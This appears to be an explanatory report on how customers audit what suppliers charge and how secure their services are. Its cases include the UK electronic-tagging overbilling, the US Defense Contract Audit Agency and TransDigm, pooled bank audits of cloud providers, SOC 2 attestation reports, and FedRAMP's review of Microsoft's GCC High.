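Bail orders typically had no end date, but the billing systems needed one, so G4S entered the year 2020 and Serco the year 3000. In one case, Serco billed about £15,500 over almost five years for an address where it had never managed to install the equipment.

Both firms said they had followed their reading of the contract and had been open about it. G4S said it had explained its billing to the ministry in writing in 2009, though its new management accepted that it was not appropriate to charge when nobody was being monitored. The justice system had also contributed to the problem. In one case, G4S told the National Audit Office that the court still hadn't sent the paperwork it needed to close an order, despite four requests. PwC could establish what the firms had billed, but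 how much they owed depended on what the contract meant.

The ministry had a strong bargaining position because it could stop paying. *Electronic Tagging* (Selous, 2014), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, explains that the ministry spent £37 million on the two firms' tagging services in 2013–14, down from £108 million the year before, because it withheld payment once it learned of the problem. By November 2013, the audit had cost more than £2 million and G4S had offered to return £23.3 million. Serco settled for £68.5 million before tax that December, and G4S settled in March 2014 for £108.9 million before tax, more than four times its first offer.

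Serco agreed to more detailed scrutiny, and PwC then reviewed its internal emails for signs of dishonesty. G4S refused, and the ministry referred it to the Serious Fraud Office, which opened a criminal investigation into both firms' contracts. In 2019 a Serco subsidiary accepted responsibility for fraud and false accounting and agreed to a £19.2 million penalty under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends prosecution as long as the company meets its terms. A G4S subsidiary reached a similar agreement over fraud in 2020, with a penalty of £38.5 million.

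These agreements concerned profits, not the disputed bills. Both subsidiaries had helped mislead the ministry about how much the contracts earned, so that it would not press for better terms. A contract manager who only read the suppliers' figures would probably not have noticed. The trial of two former Serco executives collapsed in 2021 because the Serious Fraud Office had failed to disclose evidence properly, and the office dropped its case against three former G4S executives in 2023. No court decided whether the contracts allowed the disputed bills.

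The two firms withdrew from the bidding for the new contracts, but the ministry still needed someone to run the service. According to the National Audit Office's *The new generation electronic monitoring programme*, the overbilling helped delay those contracts until July 2014, and the ministry chose G4S as its preferred bidder to supply new tags after two failed attempts to buy them.

### The US Defense Contract Audit Agency

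The Pentagon audits what contractors charge while their contracts are still running. Its Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), founded in 1965, audits about 9,000 contractors. It had 3,778 authorised staff in the 2025 financial year, about 89% of them auditors, according to DCAA's *FY 2025 Management Discussion and Analysis*. Many work permanently on contractors' sites. In the 2024 financial year, the agency shared premises with contractors at about 130 of its 220 offices, and it had around 300 employees in each of four divisions dedicated to the largest contractors, such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin.

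The auditors' access comes from both statute and contract. The U.S. Code's *Examination of records of contractor* lets the Pentagon inspect the plant and audit the records of a contractor whose final price depends on its costs or hours. On other contracts, the Pentagon may examine the records behind "certified cost or pricing data", which a contractor must certify as accurate, complete and current when it negotiates certain large contracts. The right generally lasts until three years after final payment. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Audit and Records-Negotiation* (2020) writes these rights into the contract and requires contractors to include them in many subcontracts. If a contractor refuses, DCAA's director can issue a subpoena, which a federal court can enforce.

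In the 2025 financial year, DCAA examined $788.4 billion of contract costs and reported $5.3 billion in savings, or about $7.60 for every dollar it spent. It questioned a much larger amount, which Reynolds puts at more than $18.8 billion in *DCAA Annual Report to Congress*, a summary by the consultancy HKA that gives the return as $7.50. Questioned costs are easy to confuse with savings, and one of DCAA's own web pages lists the $18.8 billion as "net savings".

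A questioned cost is only the auditor's opinion. DCAA sends its findings to a contracting officer, who negotiates with the contractor and decides which to uphold, sometimes years later. According to DCAA's *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities* (2025), officers settled $12 billion of questioned costs in 2024, mostly from earlier years, and upheld 49% of them. That share varied a lot by type of audit.

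| What DCAA audited, 2024 | Questioned amount upheld | Reported savings | Savings per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices proposed before a contract | 58% | $1,991 million | $11.70 |
| Costs already incurred | 31% | $853 million | $3.50 |
| Accounting systems, accounting standards and certified data | 53% | $2,004 million | $11.30 |
| Claims and terminated contracts | 45% | $247 million | $2.00 |
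| All audits | 49% | $5,095 million | $7.20 |

"Savings" is a generous term, because the government never paid out much of this money. If a contractor proposes $100 million and an audit helps the officer negotiate $90 million, DCAA records a saving of about $10 million. The contractor may have added some of that $10 million because it expected an audit. The 2024 total also includes an estimated $1.7 billion for finding faults in contractors' accounting. Without that estimate, the return would have been about $4.80 per dollar, which is still good.

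Audits of costs already incurred come closest to recovering money. Their return fell to $1.80 per dollar in 2025, even though officers upheld a larger share of the questioned costs (43%). Audits of proposed prices returned $16.20, so auditing pays much better before signing, when the customer can still refuse the price.

The savings figures leave out some of the deterrent effect of audits. In 2024 contractors removed $4.2 billion from their own cost submissions, either because they expected an audit or because an auditor had already queried the cost and they agreed it was a mistake. DCAA credits the full amount to its audits, although contractors might have caught some of the errors themselves.

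Contractors can delay even a powerful auditor. At the end of the 2024 financial year, 19 of the US Defense Contract Audit Agency's audits of incurred costs had run past their one-year limit. Fifteen of these, covering an estimated $19.5 billion, were late because of litigation with a single contractor.

### The commercial exemption and TransDigm

Most ordinary software falls outside this system. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on obtaining certified cost or pricing data* bars contracting officers from requiring such data when they buy a commercial product or service, broadly one of a type sold to the general public. Those contracts also omit the standard audit clause, according to GovCWiki's *Audit and Records–Negotiation*. Commercial contracts can still let the head of GAO, Congress's auditor, examine records, but that doesn't help a contracting officer who is about to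 agree on a price.

The exemption follows from a 1994 law that directed agencies to buy commercial products where they could, largely on commercial terms. The rationale is that the market already limits the price, so the buyer does not need to see the supplier's costs. This reasoning suits software fairly well, because another copy costs almost nothing to make and a price based on that cost would never pay for development. It is much weaker when the customer has no realistic alternative to the product.

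When a sole supplier does not have to reveal its costs, the buyer may have to accept its price without seeing them. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019) examined 47 parts that the Pentagon had bought from TransDigm, which makes aircraft parts. Contracting officers had asked for cost data on 16 of them, and TransDigm had refused 15 times. The one request it met was for certified data that the law required. At least five officers said they needed the part so urgently that they had to pay TransDigm's price.

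TransDigm did give its cost data to the inspector general, whose office calculated that $16.1 million of the $26.2 million the Pentagon had paid for 46 parts was excess profit. A second audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021), found at least $20.8 million in excess profit. Buyers had asked for cost data on 27 contracts and received it on two, while the inspector general obtained it for 152 of the 153 contracts in the sample. TransDigm probably cooperated because the requests came from members of Congress and the inspector general has subpoena power.

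Most of the TransDigm contracts in the first audit were too small for the certified-data rule, which then applied from $750,000. The commercial exemption mattered less, because only four of the 47 parts were commercial items. Under either exemption, an officer may ask for uncertified cost data, but the supplier can refuse.

The first audit confirmed that both TransDigm and the contracting officers had complied with the pricing law, as Inside Government Contracts' *When Compliance Is Not Enough* (2019) points out, so the Pentagon could only ask for a voluntary refund. TransDigm repaid the $16.1 million, according to Inside Defense. After the second audit, it objected that the inspector general had misleadingly calculated profit as a percentage of cost rather than revenue. The highest profit in the first audit, 4,451% of cost, is about 98% of revenue, though the dollar amount is the same either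 way.

The inspector general had reported similar problems at TransDigm in 2006 and at another manufacturer, Sundstrand, in 1998. Pentagon officials drafted two proposals to make cost data easier to obtain, but Congress left both out of its 2021 defence act. Congress has since instead raised the threshold above which suppliers need to certify their cost data, from $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts signed after 30 June 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026).

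The same 2025 law exempts "nontraditional" defence contractors from providing certified cost data and from the rules on which costs the Pentagon will pay. The category covers any company that has not worked in the past year on a contract subject to the government's Cost Accounting Standards. George Mason University researchers estimate that all but about 7.5% of defence suppliers could qualify, according to the lawyer Dan Ramish in Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025). Supporters expect the change to attract technology companies that avoid defence work because of its accounting rules, but it also means that the Pentagon will see fewer of its suppliers' costs.

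### Why the UK put cost access into statute

Britain's Ministry of Defence also buys without competition, as in the TransDigm case, but on a larger scale. It spends almost half its equipment budget on such single-source contracts, including those for nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. From 1968, an agreement with industry set the terms for these contracts. The National Audit Office's *Non-Competitive Procurement in the Ministry of Defence* (2001) describes how it worked. A formula determined the supplier's profit rate, and each side had to share the information relevant to a fair price. The ministry could examine the actual costs afterwards, which it called post-costing. Either side could take a contract to an independent review board if information withheld by one of them might have led to an excess profit or a large loss.

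In 2011 an independent review by Lord Currie found the system outdated and ineffective. According to the National Audit Office's *Improving value for money in non-competitive procurement of defence equipment* (2017), the review identified weak incentives for efficiency, too little challenge to suppliers' costs and a lack of transparency. It also found that the ministry had used post-costing sparingly, according to Liberaltus Consulting. So the ministry had formal access and specialist staff but often didn't check what a contract had actually cost.

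The Defence Reform Act 2014 replaced the agreement with legal duties. Suppliers on qualifying contracts must report their costs in a standard form, whether or not officials ask for them, and the ministry can fine suppliers that fail to report. The standard form lets officials compare one contract with another. A new regulator, the Single Source Regulations Office (SSRO), oversees the system. By the end of March 2026, 863 contracts had come under the regime, according to the SSRO's *Annual qualifying defence contract statistics* (2026).

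Some arguments about coverage and paperwork remain despite the statute. The regulator's *Review of the Single Source Regulatory Framework* (SSRO, 2026) recommended cutting duplication in the reports and allowing unilateral rulings on whether a contract falls under the regime.

### When software vendors audit their customers

Software vendors write a right to audit customers into their licences because they can't always tell when a customer is using more than it paid for. A business may, for example, buy licences for 1,000 users and then let 1,500 people use the program. Oracle's standard terms let it audit a customer's use on 45 days' written notice.

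The vendor, or an accounting firm it hires, usually asks the customer for records showing where the software is installed and who can use it. The customer may also have to run a measurement program on its machines. The auditor then compares the customer's use with the licences it bought, and the vendor and customer argue over any shortfall. Most of these disputes end in a purchase rather than a lawsuit. Microsoft's standard business terms have required a customer whose unlicensed use reaches 5% to pay for the audit and buy the missing licences at 125% of the usual price.

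Use is often hard to count because the customer and supplier may disagree about what qualifies. Diageo, the drinks company, had connected SAP's business software to newer systems that its sales staff and customers used to manage visits and place orders. SAP said these people were using its software indirectly and claimed more than £54 million. In *SAP v Diageo* (2017), England's High Court agreed that Diageo needed licences for them, but left the amount to be decided later. The dispute resembles the one over tagging, where the ministry wanted to pay per person and the suppliers billed per order.

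Courts have said less about what a vendor's auditors may examine. The confectionery maker Mars sued Oracle in California in 2015, arguing that Oracle was demanding information about machines that did not run Oracle software. The parties ended the case within months, before the court ruled on that question.

Vendors have a reason to use these rights because an audit can produce a sale. In a 2018 lawsuit, Oracle's shareholders alleged that the company used the threat of audit penalties to push customers into buying cloud subscriptions they did not want. Oracle denied wrongdoing. A federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let a narrow part proceed, and Oracle settled for $17.5 million, so the case did not establish how common the practice was. Even vendors that never abuse audits have a stronger incentive to conduct them than most customers have to audit a supplier.

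### What makes a charge audit work

DCAA and the software vendors audit routinely because they expect the audits to recover more than they cost. DCAA's savings go to the Pentagon rather than to the agency itself, but it can cite them when it asks Congress for its budget of about $700 million. The Ministry of Justice had as much to gain from an early audit of its tagging contracts, but nobody there had the job of looking for overcharges.

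A permanent staff solves that problem and also builds expertise. DCAA has its own training institute, and an auditor who works at Boeing's site for years will learn how Boeing keeps its accounts. PwC, by contrast, had to learn how two suppliers billed for tagging while the ministry was already in dispute with both.

Agreed rules make it harder for the supplier to dismiss a finding as a matter of opinion. The US government has about 75 pages of principles on which costs it will pay, with exclusions such as alcohol and lobbying. Even with these rules, contracting officers overrule DCAA on about half of the costs it questions. Audits of security or safety usually start with less agreement about what counts as a failure, and a customer that finds a weakness may get a repair but no refund. These audits therefore need funding other than refunds, and the customer has to decide to pay for them before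 it knows whether they will find anything.

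## Joint audits of cloud providers by banks

A bank may lack the money or specialists to audit a cloud provider's security alone, so some European banks share the work through pooled audits. The best-documented group is the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG), a not-for-profit association of European banks, insurers and other financial firms that dates from 2017.

In HashiCorp's *Agile with compliance*, a speaker from Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, recalls that its first request to an American provider for a full audit was "not compatible with their culture". Deutsche Börse also thought it was too small to audit a company the size of Amazon or Microsoft. After workshops with the providers and its regulator, it formed the group with other German institutions, and Dutch, Italian and Spanish banks joined later.

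An institution can join an audit only if its own contract with the provider already grants unrestricted audit rights, according to *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group*, Deutsche Börse Group's slides about the scheme. Pooling therefore doesn't help a customer that has not negotiated these rights. Each institution pays its own costs, including travel.

### How a pooled audit runs

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has published the fullest description of the procedure, in a blog post about the group's 2023 audit. The auditors first chose areas to examine, such as access management, logging and encryption, from the Cloud Controls Matrix, a list of security controls published by the not-for-profit Cloud Security Alliance. The list gives banks with different internal standards a common set of questions. The auditors then checked these areas for particular services, such as the virtual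 servers that AWS rents out, and for the data-centre regions that members used, such as Frankfurt.

The institutions and the provider agree on the scope and method of the audit together, according to DiMaria, Bako and Pfeiffer in *Pooled audits*, a webcast with panellists from Commerzbank.

The group's members supply the auditors from their own staff. Before the 2023 fieldwork, AWS gave these auditors online training and held briefings in Paris, Barcelona and London. They probably need this help, because bank auditors can't be expected to know how AWS runs its systems. But it means they learn about those systems partly from the company they are about to audit.

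During the fieldwork, AWS put evidence on a secure website, and the auditors checked samples of it and interviewed AWS specialists. Sampling makes the work manageable but can miss rare failures. For example, if AWS had left open the accounts of 2% of its departed employees, an auditor who checked 40 departures at random would have a 45% chance of finding none of these accounts (0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45).

The auditors then wrote a joint report, and each bank had to work out what it meant for its own use of AWS. The ECB's guide to outsourcing cloud services (2025) recommends that a bank be able to pursue an issue with the provider on its own if the issue affects no other member. ECIIA, the European federation of internal auditors, told the ECB in its *Template for comments* that this was in line with the CCAG's approach.

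A pooled audit covers only the provider's side of the service. AWS pointed out after the 2022 audit that customers still need their own auditors to check what they have built on the service. If a bank accidentally left a customer database open to the internet, the pooled auditors would probably not detect it.

### The audits of Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Most public accounts of these audits come from the providers, which have an interest in showing that customers trust them. The table includes a separate audit by German insurers, which hired an outside firm instead of using their own staff.

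| Provider and audit | Customers | Auditors | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2020 | CCAG, 39 members | Members' staff | Remotely |
| AWS, 2022 | CCAG, more than 50 members | Members' staff | Remotely and in Seattle, Dublin and Frankfurt |
| AWS, 2023 | CCAG, more than 50 members | Members' staff | Remotely and in Arlington, Virginia |
| AWS, 2024 | CCAG, membership not given | Members' staff | On site at two unnamed locations, in Europe and North America |
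| AWS, announced in 2026 | 36 German insurers | One outside firm | Remotely |

The CCAG figures are membership counts, and fewer members may have taken part in a particular audit. The 2022 and 2024 audits of AWS each ran from February to December, while the audit of Google took about six months.

The 2020 audit of Google took place online because of the pandemic. Urbas (2021), writing for Google in *Earning customer trust through a pandemic*, reports that the auditors examined evidence and held interviews through the company's own file-sharing and video services. Christina Hepp, an audit manager at Commerzbank, said in the same post that Google had given the group "extensive transparency into their processes and live systems". The mention of live systems suggests that the auditors saw more than documents, but it is unclear whether they could choose what to look at or only watched demonstrations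 by Google's staff.

It is also hard to tell how much the auditors inspected in person. AWS named the cities they visited in 2022 and 2023 but did not say whether they entered a data centre. The Arlington site is Amazon's second headquarters, so the work there may have been mainly meetings. By 2024 the fieldwork was entirely on site and covered topics including how AWS manages its own suppliers and whether customers can move their data elsewhere, but AWS again did not say what the auditors physically examined.

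There is much less public evidence about Microsoft. The Deutsche Börse speaker said the group audited all three large providers every year, which presumably include Microsoft.

AWS shares the results only with the participants and their regulators. The CCAG can discuss its methods with institutions considering joining, but not its findings about a particular provider. None of the providers' posts describes a weakness. The posts quote the auditors' thanks, but a provider would be unlikely to publish their complaints. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the audits found anything serious, or whether the providers fixed it.

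The group had begun its 2025 audit of AWS by July of that year. A year later, the latest audit on the AWS blog's page about the group was still the 2024 one. AWS had taken about seven months to announce the end of the 2024 audit, judging by the dates in AWS News Feed's *AWS completes the second GDV community audit with participant insurers in Germany* (2026), so the 2025 audit's absence does not necessarily mean that anything went wrong.

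### Hiring an outside firm

Some banks don't want their competitors' auditors looking at systems they use. The ECB published the 696 comments it received on a 2024 draft of its cloud guide, along with its replies, in *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation*. In one comment, Ireland's banking federation warned that joint audits could create "unacceptable" security risks by exposing a bank's data and processes to its rivals. It suggested that groups of banks hire an outside firm instead.

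German insurers have jointly audited AWS twice. For the second audit, which AWS announced in March 2026, 36 insurers with over 63% of the German insurance market by premiums used the security company DCSO. The scope came from a German government standard for cloud security. The insurers said the audit reduced the burden on each of them but still took substantial effort to plan and coordinate.

Customers who hire a firm to do the audit see less of the evidence firsthand. In the second audit, two representatives of the insurers sat in on the interviews, which AWS described as a first. AWS checked the report for factual accuracy before DCSO finalised it. Auditors commonly allow this because it catches mistakes, but it also lets the provider dispute the wording of findings.

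London's banks took longer to get started. They began developing a scheme with the accountants Grant Thornton in 2019 and had completed their first audit, of an unnamed major provider, by January 2025. The announcement by WCIT (2025), the City of London's guild for information technologists, does not explain why this took five years, but it says that more banks have since joined and further audits are under way.

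### Cost, skills and scope

Pooling can save a great deal of work. Suppose a thorough audit takes 1,000 days of auditors' time. If 50 banks each carried one out, they would spend 50,000 days in total. In a pool, each would contribute 20 days plus some time for coordination. The provider would also answer the questions only once. These numbers are invented, since the public accounts don't give the cost of an audit.

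The contract determines whether the provider can charge for its own time. The Irish federation said many suppliers waive such fees and feared that writing audit costs into contracts would encourage them to start charging. The ECB had suggested in its draft that contracts include a cost breakdown and a maximum. After several banking associations objected, it kept only the recommendation that contracts explain how to calculate the cost of an on-site audit.

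A pool also lets banks combine scarce technical skills. The ECB recommends that every participating bank send at least one technical expert, and that the members agree on the inspection plan by consensus and take turns leading the team. A group of 50 banks would need at least 50 experts, which might reduce the benefit of pooling for a small bank. The ECB originally wanted the leadership to change every year, but settled for "on a regular basis" after the internal auditors said that rotating the team systematically would be difficult.

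Agreeing on the scope is harder. A plan that needs every bank's consent will probably concentrate on the services that most banks in the group use, and a bank that relies on an unusual one may have to audit it alone. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade body, asked the ECB how a joint audit should handle banks that use different services for functions of differing importance. It added that some banks may not want to tell the others which services they use. The ECB answered that the team should agree on the scope before it starts, which does not help a bank that wants to keep its choices secret.

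### Getting information out of the provider

Even a provider that accepts the audit may be slow to produce the evidence. After the 2022 audit, the CCAG's auditors thanked the AWS team that handles audits for promoting their audit rights inside the company and "exercising constant pressure for the timely delivery of information". This suggests that the team worked hard for the auditors, but also that other parts of AWS did not treat the request as urgent, even though more than 50 financial institutions backed the group. In 2023 the auditors again thanked AWS for advocating on their behalf to obtain the assurances they needed.

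The internal auditors' federation, ECIIA, which represents 55,000 auditors, told the ECB more directly that contracts included audit rights but that the necessary information was "not always forthcoming". ECIIA called the lack of support from cloud providers a general problem that no individual bank's audit department could solve, and asked for examples of good practice. The ECB replied that it was "unable to provide good practices for this aspect" and referred the auditors to the contract terms that DORA requires and to the EU's new direct oversight of critical suppliers. ECIIA also asked how to get providers to share more detail, and the ECB again offered no good practice.

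ECIIA's comments are some of the best evidence available on cooperation, because they come from the customers' side and AWS did not select them. But ECIIA did not name a provider or count how often information was missing, and its comments cover audits by single banks as well as pooled ones.

The ECB (2024) wrote in its draft guide that cloud providers "in many cases" did not give enough detail about their infrastructure and internal controls. AWS called this "unfounded" and asked the ECB to delete the passage, pointing to the technical documentation and outside auditors' reports that it gives customers. Bitkom, a German technology trade association, made the same request in nearly identical words. The final guide discusses only what could happen if a provider withholds detail. However, the ECB still wrote that most banks rely solely on providers' statements and third-party certificates,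 and that this is not sufficient.

The ECB was less consistent in its replies. It told AWS that certificates should supplement a bank's own independent reviews. But it told several banking associations that it would be good practice to replace audits of the largest cloud providers with regular, independent certification, if supervisors confirmed the certificates. A bank that followed the second reply could do what the guide warns against. The guide is not legally binding, but supervisors will use it as a benchmark when assessing banks, according to Jones Day's *New ECB Guide on Outsourcing Cloud Services to Cloud Service Providers*.

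Pooling probably gives banks more influence over a provider, but it gives them no new legal power, since each member still depends on its own contract. AFME warned the ECB that financial firms "may not have the authority" to force providers to submit to a joint inspection. Still, much has changed since Deutsche Börse's first request, and AWS now describes its audit by the CCAG as an annual event. Regulators may be partly responsible. Pinsent Masons and FRIL's *Cloud for financial services* (2025), based on interviews and a survey of more than 30 businesses, reports that leading providers now offer financial customers special contract terms with broad audit rights because they are increasingly aware of what regulators expect. Only 17% of respondents rated access, audit and inspection rights as an important point of friction in cloud contracts, compared with 28% for termination rights. The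 percentages are rough because there were so few respondents, but they fit ECIIA's account, in which banks have audit rights in their contracts but struggle to get the information.

Providers also resist letting customers test the system directly. The ECB's draft called for banks to test their providers' disaster recovery plans, including at short notice. Google Cloud's *Template for comments* objected that separate tests by each bank would put all Google's customers at risk, because they share infrastructure. It proposed that banks assess Google's own plans and test results or, failing that, observe or take part in tests that Google runs. The ECB changed "test" to "assess". A joint team could have met much of Google's objection by attending one carefully planned test on behalf of 50 banks. Google told the ECB that it was preparing guidance for customers on pooled penetration testing, in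 which specialists imitate attackers to look for weaknesses.

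## Reports from assessors paid by the supplier

A supplier with thousands of customers can avoid most of their audits by paying for one audit of itself and sharing the report with all of them. In this attestation report, an accountant or assessor gives an opinion on the supplier's controls. The best-known kind is SOC 2, which follows standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The supplier chooses the audit firm, pays it and decides which products the report will cover. Customers can usually read the report if they agree to keep it confidential, but they can't order extra tests or inspect the auditor's working papers.

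Under some contracts, the customer agrees that asking for the assessor's report counts as exercising its audit right, so a customer who doubts the report has no further way to check. Other contracts, such as the EU institutions' 2020 terms with Microsoft, treat the report as a first step. A customer who wants more then has to explain what the report is missing without having seen the evidence behind it.

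Even auditors accept these reports in place of their own tests. A related report, SOC 1, covers a supplier's controls that affect its customers' financial statements. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, observes that when a company rents its accounting software as an online service, a SOC 1 report often replaces the tests its financial auditors used to run on the company's own machines. One weak report could therefore mislead both a supplier's customers and their auditors.

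### What a SOC 2 auditor tests

The AICPA publishes the criteria for SOC 2 reports in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the supplier decides whether to add the others. The supplier describes its own system and writes the controls meant to meet the criteria. One supplier might promise to close a departing employee's account within a day, and another within a week. The auditor judges whether each promise is adequate and tests whether the supplier kept it. Two suppliers with clean reports can therefore have quite different levels of security.

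In a Type I report, the auditor assesses only whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the auditor also samples records to see whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. A Type II report lists the tests and any failures, which makes it much more useful to a careful reader. The auditor can find several failures and still give a clean opinion if they think the supplier met the criteria overall, so a customer who reads only the opinion will miss those failures.

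The supplier can leave its subcontractors' controls out of the report, as long as the report discloses this. A software company that runs on Amazon's servers would typically leave out Amazon's controls and refer customers to Amazon's own report. The auditor also assumes that customers have certain controls of their own, such as removing their former staff's access to the service. SOC 2 auditors don't check bills, and they don't normally search the source code for flaws.

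Reports also go out of date. Suppose a customer reads a Type II report in June 2026, and it covers the year to September 2025. The auditor has tested nothing from the previous eight months. Suppliers often cover such a gap by writing a "bridge letter" themselves, stating that nothing important has changed.

### The Delve allegations

There is little public evidence on how often attestation reports are wrong, partly because customers can't repeat the tests. Most of the evidence comes from one scandal and from audit firms that have their own services to sell.

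Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sells software that collects evidence for SOC 2 and similar audits. It promised to get companies through the process in days rather than weeks or months, and told Inc. in January 2026 that it had over 1,000 customers. In *Delve*, the anonymous blogger deepdelver alleged that the company supplied fabricated evidence and depended on auditors who rubber-stamped its clients' reports. Delve disputed this. It replied that customers can choose their own auditors and that the firms in its network are widely used, according to *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) by IANS, a security research firm. IANS advised Delve's customers to get written confirmation that the auditors had designed and carried out their own tests, and to treat a control as unproven if the auditor reached a conclusion before testing ended.

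The allegations come from an anonymous accuser and concern one company's clients, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for SOC 2 reports in general. But the conflict of interest they point to is plausible, because an audit firm that gets hundreds of clients from one software company risks losing all of them by being strict with a few. KPMG cites an April 2026 article in the *Journal of Accountancy* that named undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats to independence in these arrangements.

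Coalfire, an assessment firm, thinks outright fraud is a smaller problem than the many cheap reports that are genuine but involve so little testing that they provide much less assurance than they seem to. Coalfire competes with the firms that produce these reports, so it has an interest in this view. *The Delve Scandal* (2026), by the law firm Jackson Lewis, likewise warned customers not to treat a SOC 2 report as a formality.

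A supplier's staff may also deceive an honest assessor. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee over the security of the company's government cloud platform, according to ProPublica. Prosecutors allege that she hid the platform's deficiencies from outside assessors and told colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government itself.

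### Microsoft's GCC High

The Accenture platform was subject to the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, which reviews cloud services for US agencies so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the full review. FedRAMP approval is a condition of purchase set by government policy, not an audit right in the agency's contract, and FedRAMP's main power is to withhold approval. But its reviewers face much the same problem as a customer's auditor, because they rely on evidence from the provider and on an assessor the provider hires and pays.

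GCC High is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 services for sensitive government data. ProPublica reconstructed FedRAMP's review of it from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Microsoft hired Coalfire to assess the service and later replaced Coalfire with another firm, Kratos. The Justice Department did its own evaluation, approved GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it. FedRAMP received the application that April.

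FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moves between Microsoft's servers and where Microsoft encrypts it. Anyone who intercepts data on an unencrypted stretch can read it. Microsoft said drawing such diagrams for every service was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with its email service, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper about its encryption strategy that did not show where it encrypted and decrypted the data. FedRAMP then provided a template, but the reviewers said the diagrams they got back were never detailed enough. Members of the team told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

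In October 2023 FedRAMP ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again if it still wanted approval. By then, FedRAMP had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, but it still did not have the diagrams.

Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout and found other ways to share what the reviewers wanted. John Bergin, its main contact with FedRAMP, told ProPublica that something was always missing from the diagrams "because there was no standard". That complaint is reasonable for the first requests but less convincing for the later ones, because FedRAMP had by then supplied a template and, according to the reviewers, other large providers could meet the same request.

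The assessors may have had the same difficulty. A former reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 Coalfire and Kratos each privately admitted that it was "difficult to impossible" to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence because it knew they might not want to put them in a report on a paying client. Kratos stands by its assessment. It "absolutely refutes" the idea that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions, and Microsoft says it knew of no private warnings, so the account rests on one unnamed person. FedRAMP did, however, put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

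Microsoft did not start again. At a meeting in December 2023, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department, and the department's chief information officer backed him. In summer 2024, a new FedRAMP director restarted the review with a different team, which tried to examine evidence other than the diagrams. It reviewed only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly the company fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

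FedRAMP nonetheless authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024. The team wrote in its summary that a refusal would affect the agencies already using it, and that approval with conditions for continued oversight was a "better value". FedRAMP attached a cover report warning agencies about the deficiencies and unknown risks. Microsoft says it never received the team's critical findings and has met the conditions. Justice officials also learned of Microsoft's use of China-based engineers from ProPublica, not from the review, although Microsoft says it had told the department before 2020.

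### Payment, complexity and dependence

An assessor that depends on its client for work has a reason to be lenient. Microsoft told ProPublica for an earlier article that it had hired Kratos for both its initial federal authorisations and the annual assessments that followed, so Kratos could have lost years of business by writing a harsh report. The General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that houses FedRAMP, denies that the system creates an inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards. If the former reviewer is right about the private warnings, payment is the most likely reason the assessors did not put them in writing. Payment does not explain the missing diagrams, because FedRAMP's own reviewers, whom Microsoft did not pay, couldn't get them either.

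The system's complexity may explain that better. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers told ProPublica that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled for years to map its products. People familiar with the technology blamed decades-old code. If Microsoft had no accurate map, even an unlimited right to see its documents would not have given FedRAMP one. FedRAMP would have needed the power to make Microsoft create the map, and the willingness to refuse approval until it did. Microsoft says its systems are complex because they support an unusually broad range of customers, and that it has made redesigning them a priority since 2023. Microsoft may also have been able to share more than it did. The leader of the 2024 team complained of "getting stiff-armed", and the public evidence does not show how much of the delay came from inability and how much from reluctance.

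FedRAMP approved a service it could not assess for other reasons, mainly that agencies could deploy GCC High during the review. Each year of delay brought in more agencies and defence contractors, which made refusal harder. Early deployment also put the Justice Department on Microsoft's side, since without FedRAMP's approval the department would have borne the blame for a serious hack. FedRAMP gave way even though it did not depend on Microsoft for income. Having the government pay the assessor might have produced a franker report, but it probably would not have changed the decision.

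### FedRAMP's 2026 rules

In June 2026 FedRAMP brought its requirements together in the Consolidated Rules for 2026. It also opened a new route to approval, called 20x, to all providers that are ready for it (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). Approval is now called certification and comes in four classes. FedRAMP's certification rules (2026) set out most of the differences between the classes, and its *Certification Package Overview* (2026) gives the timetable for updates.

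| Class under 20x | Closest old level | Yearly assessment against FedRAMP's rules | Automated checks per security indicator | Provider updates its documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Optional | Optional | Every 3 months (recommended) |
| B | Low | Required | At least 1 (recommended) | Monthly |
| C | Moderate | Required | At least 2 | Every 2 weeks |
| D | High | Required | At least 4 | Weekly |

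A provider can use a SOC 2 Type II report from the past 12 months to get a FedRAMP Class A certificate. FedRAMP asks for the complete report, evidence of the audit engagement, and an explanation of how the provider meets some of FedRAMP's own rules. It tells providers that just writing "see SOC 2 report" is "not particularly helpful".

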